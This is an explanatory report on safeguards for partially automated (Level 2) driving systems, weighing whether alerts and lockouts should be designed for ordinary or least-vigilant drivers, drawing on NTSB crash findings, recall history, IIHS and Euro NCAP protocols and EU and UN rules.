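# Designing driver-assistance safeguards for the least vigilant drivers

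## Partial automation, its safeguards and the driver they are designed for

Partial automation is a driver-assistance feature that steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver keeps watching the road. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. The industry uses a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which classes these systems as Level 2. Car makers build in safeguards, which are design features that keep the driver attentive or limit the harm when the driver is not. Designers have to make assumptions about driver behaviour to decide when to issue an alert or disable the feature, and drivers differ a great deal. The dispute is over whether to design for the ordinary driver, who lapses now and then, the least vigilant driver, or each individual driver, based on behaviour the car measures.

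### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

A Level 2 system holds a chosen speed, slows to keep a gap behind slower traffic and keeps the car in the centre of its lane, often for long stretches. The driver must do everything else. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, this includes monitoring the surroundings and detecting both hazards and failures of the automation.

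Staying attentive is harder with partial automation than when steering by hand. In manual driving, a moment's inattention shows up as a drift towards the lane marking, but with partial automation the car stays centred whether or not the driver is looking. Because the system seldom fails, a long glance away usually ends well, which gives drivers a reason to take longer ones. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, add that product names and advertising lead some drivers to expect a car that drives itself. With the system on, drivers also do forbidden things more often and for longer, and believe that doing them is safer than in manual driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, considers partial automation a convenience. The institute knows of no evidence that it makes driving safer, and warns that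 it makes it easier for attention to wander.

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over the weeks, the drivers responded to alerts faster, but they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. The group was small, mostly men (12 of 14), and all drove the same model of car, so it does not represent drivers in general.

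### What a designer can set

Designers have three things to decide: what the car monitors, when and how its alerts escalate, and who may use the feature and where.

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer a driver's attention from outward signs. Some cars measure steering force and register only small turns of the wheel, so a driver whose hands rest still on the rim counts as absent until he or she nudges it. Others detect hand contact directly with a touch-sensitive wheel. Cameras that track the eyes or head give a better indication of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. But cameras still infer attention from where the face or eyes point, and Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

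The designer then picks a threshold, the measured level of inattention at which the system issues an alert, such as a set number of seconds with no hand on the wheel or with the eyes off the road. Regulators and rating bodies now prescribe some of these values. With a given sensor, a stricter threshold produces fewer missed lapses (inattention that draws no alert) but more false alarms (alerts to a driver who was paying attention). A better sensor can reduce both errors.

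An attention reminder is an alert that tells the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel. It escalates when it grows stronger because the driver has not responded. On the Teslas in the month-long study, the sequence began silently with a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, text asking for a slight turning force and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the hands turned red, the flashing quickened and a short tone sounded, then two tones. At the last stage, a large icon appeared in the centre of the display, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed, and the steering feature was unavailable for the rest of the drive. The software could also skip the early stages.

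A mild first alert annoys drivers less and is less likely to startle them into braking or swerving. Sound has to follow because a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see a visual alert. Slowing the car reduces the severity of any collision and puts pressure on a driver who has been ignoring the alerts. Most systems keep steering while they slow the car so that it stays in its lane, and some place an emergency call.

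Limits on access come last in that sequence, but a designer can also impose them before the trip begins. A lockout makes the feature unavailable for a set time, or for the rest of the trip, after a driver ignores the alerts. A suspension lasts for days or longer and is based on a driver's record of lockouts or warnings. Other limits apply to every driver. For its top rating, IIHS requires that the feature not work above 80 mph or when automatic emergency braking or lane-departure protection is switched off, and that the driver start or confirm every automated lane change. A manufacturer can also restrict the feature to certain kinds of road.

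Few systems came near that standard. Of the 14 that IIHS rated under its March 2024 protocol, one earned "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor". None got the top mark for driver monitoring, where the two Ford systems did best with "acceptable". One of them, BlueCruise, was in use in both fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated.

### Where low vigilance comes from

Driver disengagement is the driver's failure to attend to the road, whatever the cause. Four different causes can produce the same reading on a monitor, and a safeguard that addresses one may do little about another.

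The mildest form of inattention is a momentary lapse. A careful driver looks at the navigation screen a little too long, hears an alert and looks back at the road. Attention reminders suit this case well.

A lasting habit of doing other things while the system steers is harder to deal with. The driver answers each reminder promptly and returns to the phone, so each alert succeeds, but over the whole trip the driver still watches very little of the road. The Tesla drivers who grew quicker to respond while looking away more were moving toward this habit.

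Sleepiness and drunkenness are temporary, but they last for hours and weaken a driver's ability to respond to an alert. An alert only has to interrupt a driver who is merely distracted, but a drunk driver is still impaired after looking up. In practice, these causes often overlap. In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two Ford cases, the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by substance use and was also speeding, probably using a phone and relying too much on the automation.

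Misuse can also be deliberate, as when a driver understands the instructions and disregards them, or looks for a way to satisfy the sensor without watching the road. Mueller and colleagues think that alerts without physical consequences may fail with some of these drivers, and they cite test-track research in which some drivers stayed disengaged long enough to trigger the last-resort measures. Engineers and lawyers call misuse foreseeable when a maker can reasonably expect it from some of its customers.

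"The least vigilant driver" can therefore mean a particular person or any driver at a particular time. A record of ignored alerts would identify habitual and deliberate misusers, who could then be locked out or suspended from using the feature. Lapses and passing states, however, can happen to anyone. A conscientious nurse driving home after a double shift may be the least vigilant driver on the road for twenty minutes, and nothing in her record would have predicted it. Refusing the feature to bad drivers would not help in her case, which requires a safeguard that works on any driver in any condition.

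### Designing for a percentile

Engineers who design for a varied population often use a percentile, the value that a stated share of people fall below, rather than the average. They then design the product so that everyone up to that value can use it safely.

The best-known argument against designing for the average person comes from the US Air Force. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took the body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten that matter for clothing, including height, chest circumference and sleeve length. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30 per cent. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were average in height, 302 of those were also average in chest circumference, and 143 of those were also average in sleeve length. The next six measurements reduced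 the group to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and nobody was average on all ten. This happened even though the measurements are correlated, since big men tend to be big all over. After five measurements 28 men remained, compared with the six or so expected if the measurements were unrelated (arithmetic from his table).

He proposed designing for a range of people. A doorway built for the average man makes about half the population stoop, while one high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95 per cent of the Air Force group walk through upright.

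US road designers apply the same idea to the distance a driver must be able to see ahead in order to stop. The formula is d = 1.47·V·t + 1.075·V²/a, with d in feet, V the speed in miles per hour, t the driver's reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in feet per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), whose design manual engineers call the Green Book, sets t at 2.5 seconds. AASHTO (1994) said this value should be larger than the average reaction time and large enough for nearly all drivers.

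According to Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety*, the manual's 2.5-second reaction time drew on an experiment with 321 drivers who expected to brake. They took 0.66 seconds on average, but about one in ten took 1.5 seconds or longer, and surprise added roughly another second, for a total of 2.5. *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a Federal Highway Administration guide, gives a design stopping distance of 730 feet at 70 mph, while the mean driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes harder, needs about 415 feet.

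Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, have since recommended a lower figure of 2.2 seconds while keeping the principle. This was the 90th percentile in crashes and near-crashes that cameras recorded during volunteers' everyday driving. Because the percentile is taken over events, the same person could be among the slowest tenth in one event and not in another, so the road precedent already covers drivers who are briefly slow as well as those who are usually slow.

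In their survey of earlier research, reaction times to an unexpected object on test tracks had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 seconds in recordings of everyday driving. The averages were much closer together. Some of the extra spread must come from the variety of real hazards, but a designer who relies only on trials will probably underestimate how much slower the slowest drivers are than the typical one.

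The precedent closest to driver attention comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA (2013) issued voluntary guidelines for built-in devices such as radios and navigation systems; they do not deal with driver assistance. To test whether a task is fit to do while driving, 24 people, six from each of four age groups, perform it once in a simulator while following another car at 50 mph. At least 21 of the 24 must meet each of three limits:

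- no more than 15 per cent of their glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds;
- their glances away average 2 seconds or less;
- their glances away total 12 seconds or less.

Twenty-one is 85 per cent of 24, rounded up. NHTSA chose the 85th percentile because traffic engineers commonly design to it and it covers the vast majority of drivers.

The 12-second limit came from tuning a radio by hand, which NHTSA took as the most distraction that a device should cause. Among 90 people in a simulator, the 85th percentile of total time with eyes off the road was 11.97 seconds, and on a test track it was 12.1 seconds. An earlier industry guideline used the same task and percentile but reached 20 seconds, by multiplying the 85th-percentile glance length by the 85th-percentile number of glances. NHTSA rejected this calculation, partly because a driver who takes long glances may well need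 fewer of them. Hardly anyone is average on every measure, as Daniels argued, and the industry calculation overlooked that hardly anyone is extreme on every measure either.

Even so, the 85 per cent rule leaves out the drivers at issue here. Three of the 24 participants can exceed a limit by any amount and the task still passes. The procedure also requires participants to be in good general health, tells them that their primary responsibility is to drive safely, and has the experimenter discard the trial of anyone who is not genuinely trying to follow the instructions. These rules are sensible for judging a radio menu, but they exclude sleepy, drunk and wilful drivers even from the worst 15 per cent. Road design has made a similar exclusion. FHWA records that the 1938 definition of design speed referred to the speed adopted by the faster group of drivers "but not, necessarily, by the small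 percentage of ...".

The precedents support designing for people well beyond the average, but not for the most extreme cases. They also differ from attention reminders in how they affect everyone else. A taller doorway doesn't inconvenience short people, and a longer view of the road costs money but doesn't bother alert drivers. An attention reminder timed for somebody half asleep, however, also goes off for a driver who glanced at a mirror. The three positions disagree about this burden on alert drivers.

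One position favours a uniform safeguard, which has the same settings for every driver, and would set it for the ordinary driver, because people resent alerts they do not need and start to ignore them. A second would also use a uniform safeguard but set it for the least vigilant driver, because makers can foresee the misuse and it may kill other road users. A third favours an adaptive safeguard, whose settings change with the driver's measured state, the road or the driver's record, so that the strictest treatment applies only to the drivers who need it, and only when they need it.

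## The case for designing around the ordinary driver

Car makers can defend mild safeguards by arguing that whoever drives a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road, and that the maker has said so. Most drivers look up at the first alert, the argument goes, so a gentle reminder is enough for them. Stricter settings would bother everyone because of what a few people do, and annoyed drivers would switch the feature off or buy a car with fewer alerts. Drunk driving, the worst case, is a crime, and no alert will make a drunk driver sober. People who argue this way accept that some customers misuse the feature, but they want the law to deal with those customers and the alerts to suit the rest. The argument draws on owners' manuals, company statements after crashes and industry-funded research.

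### The driver's responsibility

According to the NTSB, Ford's manual for the Mustang Mach-E makes owners responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times and describes BlueCruise as an aid that does not relieve them of that duty. Before Tesla drivers can enable Autopilot, they must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and "maintain control and responsibility for your car", according to a Tesla FAQ quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati. Before first using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 feature, drivers click through a notice that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", as InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* reported. The owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* also makes drivers responsible for learning the feature's limits.

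The argument is partly about fairness. A driver who agrees to watch the road and then picks up a phone has made a choice, and it seems wrong to make customers who kept their word bear the consequences. Incentives matter too, because a driver who trusts the car to catch every lapse has less reason to stay attentive.

But many drivers have not taken in what the makers told them. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study by the German automotive engineering firm fka, surveyed 112 US owners and found that 90 had either not read the manual or knew of no conditions in which it advised against using the feature. Manuals also leave out some limitations. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, and the NTSB found that the manual does not specifically mention this. Both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph when they hit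 stationary cars.

Better instructions would probably not have prevented either crash. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in them, and it wrote of the "limited effectiveness of directives and warnings" against driver disengagement. The fka survey also found a gap between knowing the rule and following it. Owners of hands-free systems mostly agreed that drivers in general must give the road as much attention as they would without assistance, with an average rating of 4.13 out of 5, but the average fell to 3.35 when they rated whether they did this themselves.

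The NTSB prefers systems designed to keep drivers involved, such as steering that lets the driver share control. This steering holds the lane less precisely, and drivers rely on it less because they can feel the imprecision. They can feel it only when their hands are on the wheel.

The argument from responsibility is harder to defend when the risk falls on other people on the road. All three people who died in the Ford crashes were driving other vehicles, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. A driver who clicks through a warning can accept a risk for themselves, but not for the man in the stopped Honda in San Antonio. A defender could answer that everyone who drives puts strangers at risk, and that society handles this with licences, fines and lawsuits. But fines and lawsuits come after the harm. If a maker can cheaply lower the risk beforehand, the driver's blame is a poor reason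 not to.

### Ford's answer to the NTSB

Responding to the NTSB's findings in 2026, a Ford spokesperson told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". Ford promised to consider the NTSB's recommendations seriously. It described them to CarPro as suggestions for future product design (*NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*). Ford also holds that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the road, according to Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*.

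The statement about defects means only that the equipment did what Ford expected. Ford's representatives had told investigators that, at highway speed and at night, they would not expect the current generation of sensors to detect a stationary car with enough certainty to brake for it. The NTSB criticized the design. It objected that drivers could set the car's speed control up to 20 mph over the limit, use hands-free mode in work zones and turn off automatic emergency braking. It also named Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash. Noble reports that drivers of BlueCruise version 1.4 or later must have emergency braking on. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the updated BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. NHTSA, which has the enforcement power that the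 NTSB lacks, still had three investigations into the system open at the time.

The statement about alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash, where the Ford driver was impaired, much better than the San Antonio one. In San Antonio the impaired driver was the man in the Honda, and the NTSB thought this might explain why he had stopped in the centre lane. It ruled out intoxication as a factor for the Ford driver, who was following navigation directions to a charging station and looking repeatedly at the screen. He resembles an ordinary driver far more than a reckless one, so the San Antonio crash counts against Ford's safeguards even by the standard that Ford's defenders prefer.

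### Whether drivers respond to the first alert

The industry's own evidence about ordinary drivers comes largely from the fka study. VDA, the German carmakers' association, commissioned the study, which appeared as number 369 in the series of FAT, the German car industry's research association. Germany did not allow hands-free use of steering assistance at the time, and the carmakers wanted to know whether allowing it would make drivers less attentive, slower to step in or more likely to misuse the system.

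Between August 2021 and November 2022, fka and its partners compared systems that checked for hands on the wheel with hands-free systems that tracked the driver's gaze. They ran a road test around Munich, four simulator experiments in Germany and the United States, and the owner survey. Most reminders ended at the first stage, and drivers usually complied quickly with either kind of system. In some cases, drivers let the alerts escalate until the feature switched off and the car began to brake. More of these cases occurred with hands-free systems.

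The international standard that fka followed separates direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself create a hazard, as when a driver turns the feature on where it is not designed to work. Indirect misuse makes the driver less able to cope with a hazard, usually because the driver watches the road too little. The study mainly measured indirect misuse. Drivers with hands-free systems spent no more effort on unrelated activities than drivers with hands-on systems, and in one simulator experiment they spent less. Some of the hands-on drivers took their hands off the wheel anyway. The firm concluded that, with gaze monitoring, allowing hands-free driving does not by itself increase foreseeable misuse.

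The simulator experiments also counted accidents in situations that fka had designed to be close to the limit of what a driver could control:

| Situation | Accidents, hands-on system | Accidents, hands-free system |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or end of lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| Car ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
| Car drifts out of its lane | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |

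Combined, the figures are 2.4 per cent for hands-on systems and 2.6 per cent for hands-free ones, which is no real difference. The middle row deserves some attention because in both Ford crashes a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before the impact. Hands-free drivers did worse in that row, but six accidents are too few to show that this was more than chance. The firm advised care with hands-free designs where a driver may have to steer suddenly.

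The study is decent evidence that ordinary drivers respond to reminders at first, but it provides very little evidence about the least vigilant ones. Its finding on misuse compares two kinds of partial automation, so it would hold even if both made drivers less attentive than manual driving does. In the road test, an experimenter was present only on the hands-free drives, and few people misuse a car in front of an observer. The firm says its results apply to short-term use by people who are open to new technology and have no experience of Level 2. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study changed their habits over weeks, which a short trial would miss.

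The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but he still looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

### What strict settings cost everyone else

Some attentive drivers would lose a lot if false alarms made the feature a nuisance. Participants in fka's studies preferred hands-free driving because it was more comfortable. TechSpot describes an Uber driver named Hashimi whose score in the Uber app, which tracks braking and acceleration, rose from 70 to 98 per cent when his Tesla did the driving. He said the car once stopped for two pedestrians he had not noticed. An owner like him has reason to resent a system that refuses to work because other people abuse it. But his account also suggests that even someone who drives for a living can miss pedestrians in front of him.

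Some evidence also suggests that stricter settings bring little benefit. One of fka's simulator experiments compared a system that reminded drivers to look at the road after 3 seconds with one that waited 5. Drivers with the 3-second version responded no better to the reminders and were no further from a collision when the system reached its limits. If a shorter timer produces more alerts without improving safety, the maker should keep the longer one.

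The San Antonio crash partly supports this. In the final five seconds the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second. Ford's 5-second timer gave no alert, and a 3-second timer would not have either, because the count restarted whenever the camera registered a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds, and his glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, looks for an alert once a driver has spent 10 seconds in any 30 looking away, and the count restarts only after a 2-second look at the road. That rule is much stricter on somebody who keeps returning to a screen, but it should seldom trouble a driver who checks a mirror. The argument about burden depends on stricter rules annoying all drivers equally, which this rule does not do.

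Ford did make a similar trade-off openly with its cruise control. It chose not to have the car slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for cars, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. That is a sound reason to limit false braking but a weaker one to limit attention reminders, since a needless chime does not endanger the car behind. If anything, the cruise control decision calls for firmer reminders, because it leaves the driver as the main protection against hitting a stopped car.

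### Drivers who switch off or buy another car

Drivers who switch off a driver-assistance feature because its safeguards annoy them may be no less safe than before. They lose the safeguards' protection, but this counts against strict settings only if driving without the feature is more dangerous, and studies have not shown that partial automation lowers crash rates. A Ford owner who stops using BlueCruise still has automatic emergency braking, which is on by default in manual driving too.

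A more serious worry is that a company that tightened its alerts alone could lose the drivers who most needed them to a maker with looser ones, and the roads would be no safer. This is a good reason for one maker to hesitate, and for regulators to set a rule that binds every maker, which is the usual remedy. The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warnings apply in manual driving as well as with partial automation, so drivers cannot escape them by turning the automation off. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

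### Drunk driving

Defenders of designing around the ordinary driver have a strong argument about drunk driving. The police and the courts already deal with it, and an attention reminder adds little to what they do. Ford designed the Mach-E's driver monitoring system to detect only distraction, not impairment or drowsiness.

Makers can change more than alerts, though. The Philadelphia driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB judged that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert her sooner or make the crash less severe. A speed cap works equally well whether or not the driver is drunk. The NTSB also repeated an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles have technology that can detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA missed the deadline Congress had set for a rule requiring technology to prevent impaired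 driving.

The point about crime also doesn't cover every impaired driver. An exhausted nurse driving home after a double shift is as hard for the Mach-E's monitor to recognise as a drunk driver, and few people would call her a criminal.

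## The case for designing around the least vigilant driver

A company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars cannot know which customers will read messages at 70 mph or doze off after a night shift, but it can be sure that some will. People who want stricter safeguards argue that the company should design for those customers. It can act once, in software, for every car it builds, whereas with a warning in the manual it has to persuade each driver separately. If it does nothing, much of the harm falls on strangers who never agreed to the risk.

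The NTSB and IIHS both reason broadly this way. So does Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who has argued for years that people are bad at supervising automation that rarely fails, and that makers should not blame drivers for lapses the design makes likely.

### Misuse that makers can foresee

The NTSB expects people to become inattentive when they are asked to monitor automation. It cites decades of research from several industries in which people could not keep their attention on the systems they were supposed to watch. The agency distinguishes mind-wandering, which happens when people have too little to do, from deliberate misuse, as when a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, played a game on his phone while Autopilot was on.

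A carmaker can find signs of both in its own data. On the trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and registered force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The sensor doesn't detect a still hand, so the driver may have held the wheel for longer, but the car kept steering either way.

In a more recent study of everyday driving, which the NTSB cites, drivers with hands-on systems received a first warning for letting go of the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. The warnings were spread unevenly among drivers, and some were probably false alarms. Still, a maker whose cars issue this many warnings should know that people let go.

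The design of a driver-assistance system also seems to affect how many people misuse it. In an IIHS survey of owners from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 per cent for one make to 52 per cent for another. Owners who were more comfortable with this also did more unrelated things while driving. Differences between the brands' buyers may explain part of this fourfold gap, but probably not all of it. If the product's name, marketing and behaviour shape what drivers do with it, the maker is partly responsible for the result.

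Makers have to look for misuse to foresee it, though, and some look much harder than others. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board post and of the other from the NTSB. The data its cars sent back did not show whether an airbag had gone off. NHTSA requires makers to report crashes that involve Level 2 systems, and between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 of them, about 85 per cent of the total. No other maker reported more than 99. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmitted automatically, and the NTSB thinks other makers are probably missing crashes, so the counts are poor evidence of whose cars are safer.

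The argument from foreseeability has a weakness, because a company that collects little data can truthfully say that it has seen little misuse. To address this, the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes and to record the alerts they gave. NHTSA had planned to consult on adding data on partial automation to crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025.

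### Foreseeable misuse in American law

US law requires a maker to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. The leading case on what counts as a defect is *United States v. General Motors* (1975), which lawyers call the "Wheels" case. General Motors had sold pickup trucks whose wheels sometimes broke, and it blamed owners for overloading them, often with camper bodies. The federal appeals court in Washington held that vehicles are defective if a significant number of them fail in normal operation. The court included failures from what it called ordinary abuse, meaning abuse by owners that the maker could reasonably have foreseen, but not failures from normal wear with age.

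Under the ruling, if many customers predictably break the same rule, breaking it counts as part of how people use the product, even if the maker objects that it was against the rules.

Applying the ruling to driver assistance takes a further step, however, because the GM wheels broke, while a steering feature that keeps working as the driver reads a phone has not. In this narrow sense, Ford was right that investigators found no equipment failure in BlueCruise. NHTSA took that step in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies. It warned that a system may pose an unreasonable safety risk if it lets drivers hand over control without allowing for the foreseeable case in which a distracted driver has to take it back. Under this reading, a feature can be defective even when every part works as the engineers intended.

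The largest application so far came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. The recall report said that the feature's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent driver misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the recall, so no court considered whether weak safeguards amount to a defect.

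Tesla's remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

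At the same time, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. A safeguard that drivers can turn off protects those who keep it on, and they are seldom the least vigilant. The review was still open in 2025.

### Who can prevent it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For partial automation, the best evidence that the carmaker is that party comes from comparing cars already on sale. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that none of the 14 systems did well in every category of the test, but that at least one system did well in each category. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that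 the fixes were readily available and that some might need only a software update.

When the test driver looked away from the road with both hands full, Lexus's Teammate gave an audible and visual alert after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven other systems had not combined two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Because these cars competed in the same market, it is hard to argue that earlier alerts are too expensive to build.

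Some safeguards place almost no burden on attentive drivers. Ford restricts hands-free BlueCruise to highways it has mapped and approved, and the NTSB praised this because it does not rely on drivers to obey an instruction. Keeping automatic emergency braking on whenever driver assistance is active is also a small burden, since few careful drivers would want to switch it off.

Capping the feature's speed would inconvenience attentive drivers more, because many of them exceed the posted limit. The NTSB accepted that drivers who are allowed to set their cruising speed 20 mph over the posted limit remain responsible for that choice. But it said that expecting them to weigh the choice against the limitations of emergency braking, including its trouble with stationary objects at night, is not an effective safety strategy. The hands-on version of BlueCruise can run at up to 113 mph, well above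 the speeds at which anyone tests emergency braking.

### What the NTSB asked for

Federal progress towards a standard that accounts for misuse has been slow. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring that would minimise disengagement, prevent complacency and "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation". Once the standards existed, it wanted NHTSA to require a monitor that met them in every new Level 2 car.

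Six years later, the United States has no such standard. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest in the work and that NHTSA could write the standards without SAE's help. NHTSA presented early research results at a public meeting that November. In March 2026, the NTSB closed its requests to NHTSA, replaced them with a new one and graded the agency's response as acceptable because the research was continuing. It also closed its request to SAE, with a grade of unacceptable because SAE had never replied.

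In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) set out six new recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

- The Transportation Department should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. They should cover keeping emergency braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring on together, designing systems that keep drivers involved, reducing complacency and misuse, and setting top speeds that match what the whole system can handle.
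- NHTSA should require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. At a minimum, the monitor must warn about short glances that add up over time, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. Two further recommendations to NHTSA cover crash notification and data recording.
- Ford should make the same three improvements to the monitors in its new vehicles. It should also require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and reduce how far drivers can set their speed above the limit.

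The 2020 request described a goal and left engineers to work out which kinds of misuse to cover. The 2026 version keeps the goal but adds a list of minimum features, which will be easier to test and put into a regulation. However, makers may do only what is on the list. None of the three features would necessarily detect a sleepy driver whose eyes are open and pointed at the road. The NTSB's separate recommendation on detecting alcohol would not cover that driver either.

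Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, not cars already on the road, even though Tesla's recall had shown that a maker can change its safeguards remotely. The guidelines the NTSB wants from the Transportation Department would not bind makers, but the NTSB pointed out that NHTSA's 2013 distraction guidelines became an accepted reference in the industry without being mandatory. All four versions of the department's automated-vehicle policy deal with Levels 3 to 5, and there is no federal guidance for Level 2, where the human has to watch the road the whole time.

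### What the rules demand now

The requirements are more exact outside the United States and in the ratings that car buyers read. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes tests in which a driver imitates misuse. On a straight road in daylight, the driver turns the feature on, looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, picks up a foam block the size of a phone and holds that position while the car responds. In other trials, engineers cover the camera, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face or strap a weight to the wheel to imitate a hand. They run almost every test three times and count the worst result.

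Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points for detecting a wider set of conditions, including a single long look away, repeated short ones, phone use, drowsiness, impairment by alcohol or drugs, sleep, and a driver who has stopped responding. The EU's mandatory distraction warnings are narrower than either rating.

| Scheme | First alert | Repeated short glances | Lockout | Whose behaviour it is set for |
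|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS protocol, 2024 | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds for "good", 15 for "acceptable" | Not tested | For the rest of the drive, as one of three emergency measures needed for "good" | A driver who looks down, holds a phone and ignores every alert, or who tries to fool the wheel sensor |
| Euro NCAP driver-engagement protocol, 2026 | After a look away of 3 to 4 seconds | After 10 seconds away in any 30, or by another method the maker proposes | None | Distracted, sleepy, impaired and unresponsive drivers, across a wide range of ages and builds |
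| EU distraction-warning law | After 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h | No requirement | None | Any driver who takes one long look away, with or without automation |

UN Regulation 171, which specifically covers Level 2 systems, has been in force since September 2024 in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, which do not include the United States. It requires a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds and obliges makers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze. The ministry proposed to bring it in from 2027.

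IIHS has the only lockout rule in the table, and it is mild. The lockout comes only after the car begins an emergency slowdown, which may be as late as 35 seconds after the driver stops paying attention. At 70 mph, a car travels about two-thirds of a mile in that time. After a lockout, the driver can get the feature back by restarting the car. IIHS reasons that people who ignore alerts for that long are either in distress or misusing the system, and its rule covers them. It doesn't cover habitual phone users who look up at each reminder, who are probably more common.

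Euro NCAP would have the car act much sooner when a driver stops responding. A driver counts as unresponsive after failing to look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning. Within another 5 seconds, the car must give a distinct warning and begin its emergency function, which brings it to a safe stop or a very low speed. The function therefore begins at most about 12 seconds after the driver first looks away, in which time a car at 70 mph travels about a quarter of a mile. But this part of the protocol is worth only 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring, and a carmaker can forgo these points and still score well.

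Euro NCAP comes closest to road designers' percentile approach in how it handles differences between drivers. To earn any monitoring points, a system must work for drivers aged about 16 to 80, all skin tones on the standard six-point scale, eyelid openings of 6 to 12 millimetres, and body sizes from the 5th-percentile woman to the 95th-percentile man. These ranges cover physical traits. For attentiveness, Euro NCAP lists conditions to detect but sets no percentile.

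The protocol also makes allowances for ordinary drivers. If a car warns a distracted driver and makes its safety systems more sensitive, the maker may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver acknowledges the first. The car then relies on collision warnings or braking, which must come at least 0.2 seconds sooner than they would for an attentive driver. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) adds a drive on public roads in which testers note irrelevant alerts, and Euro NCAP may withhold points if a feature has serious problems with driver acceptance.

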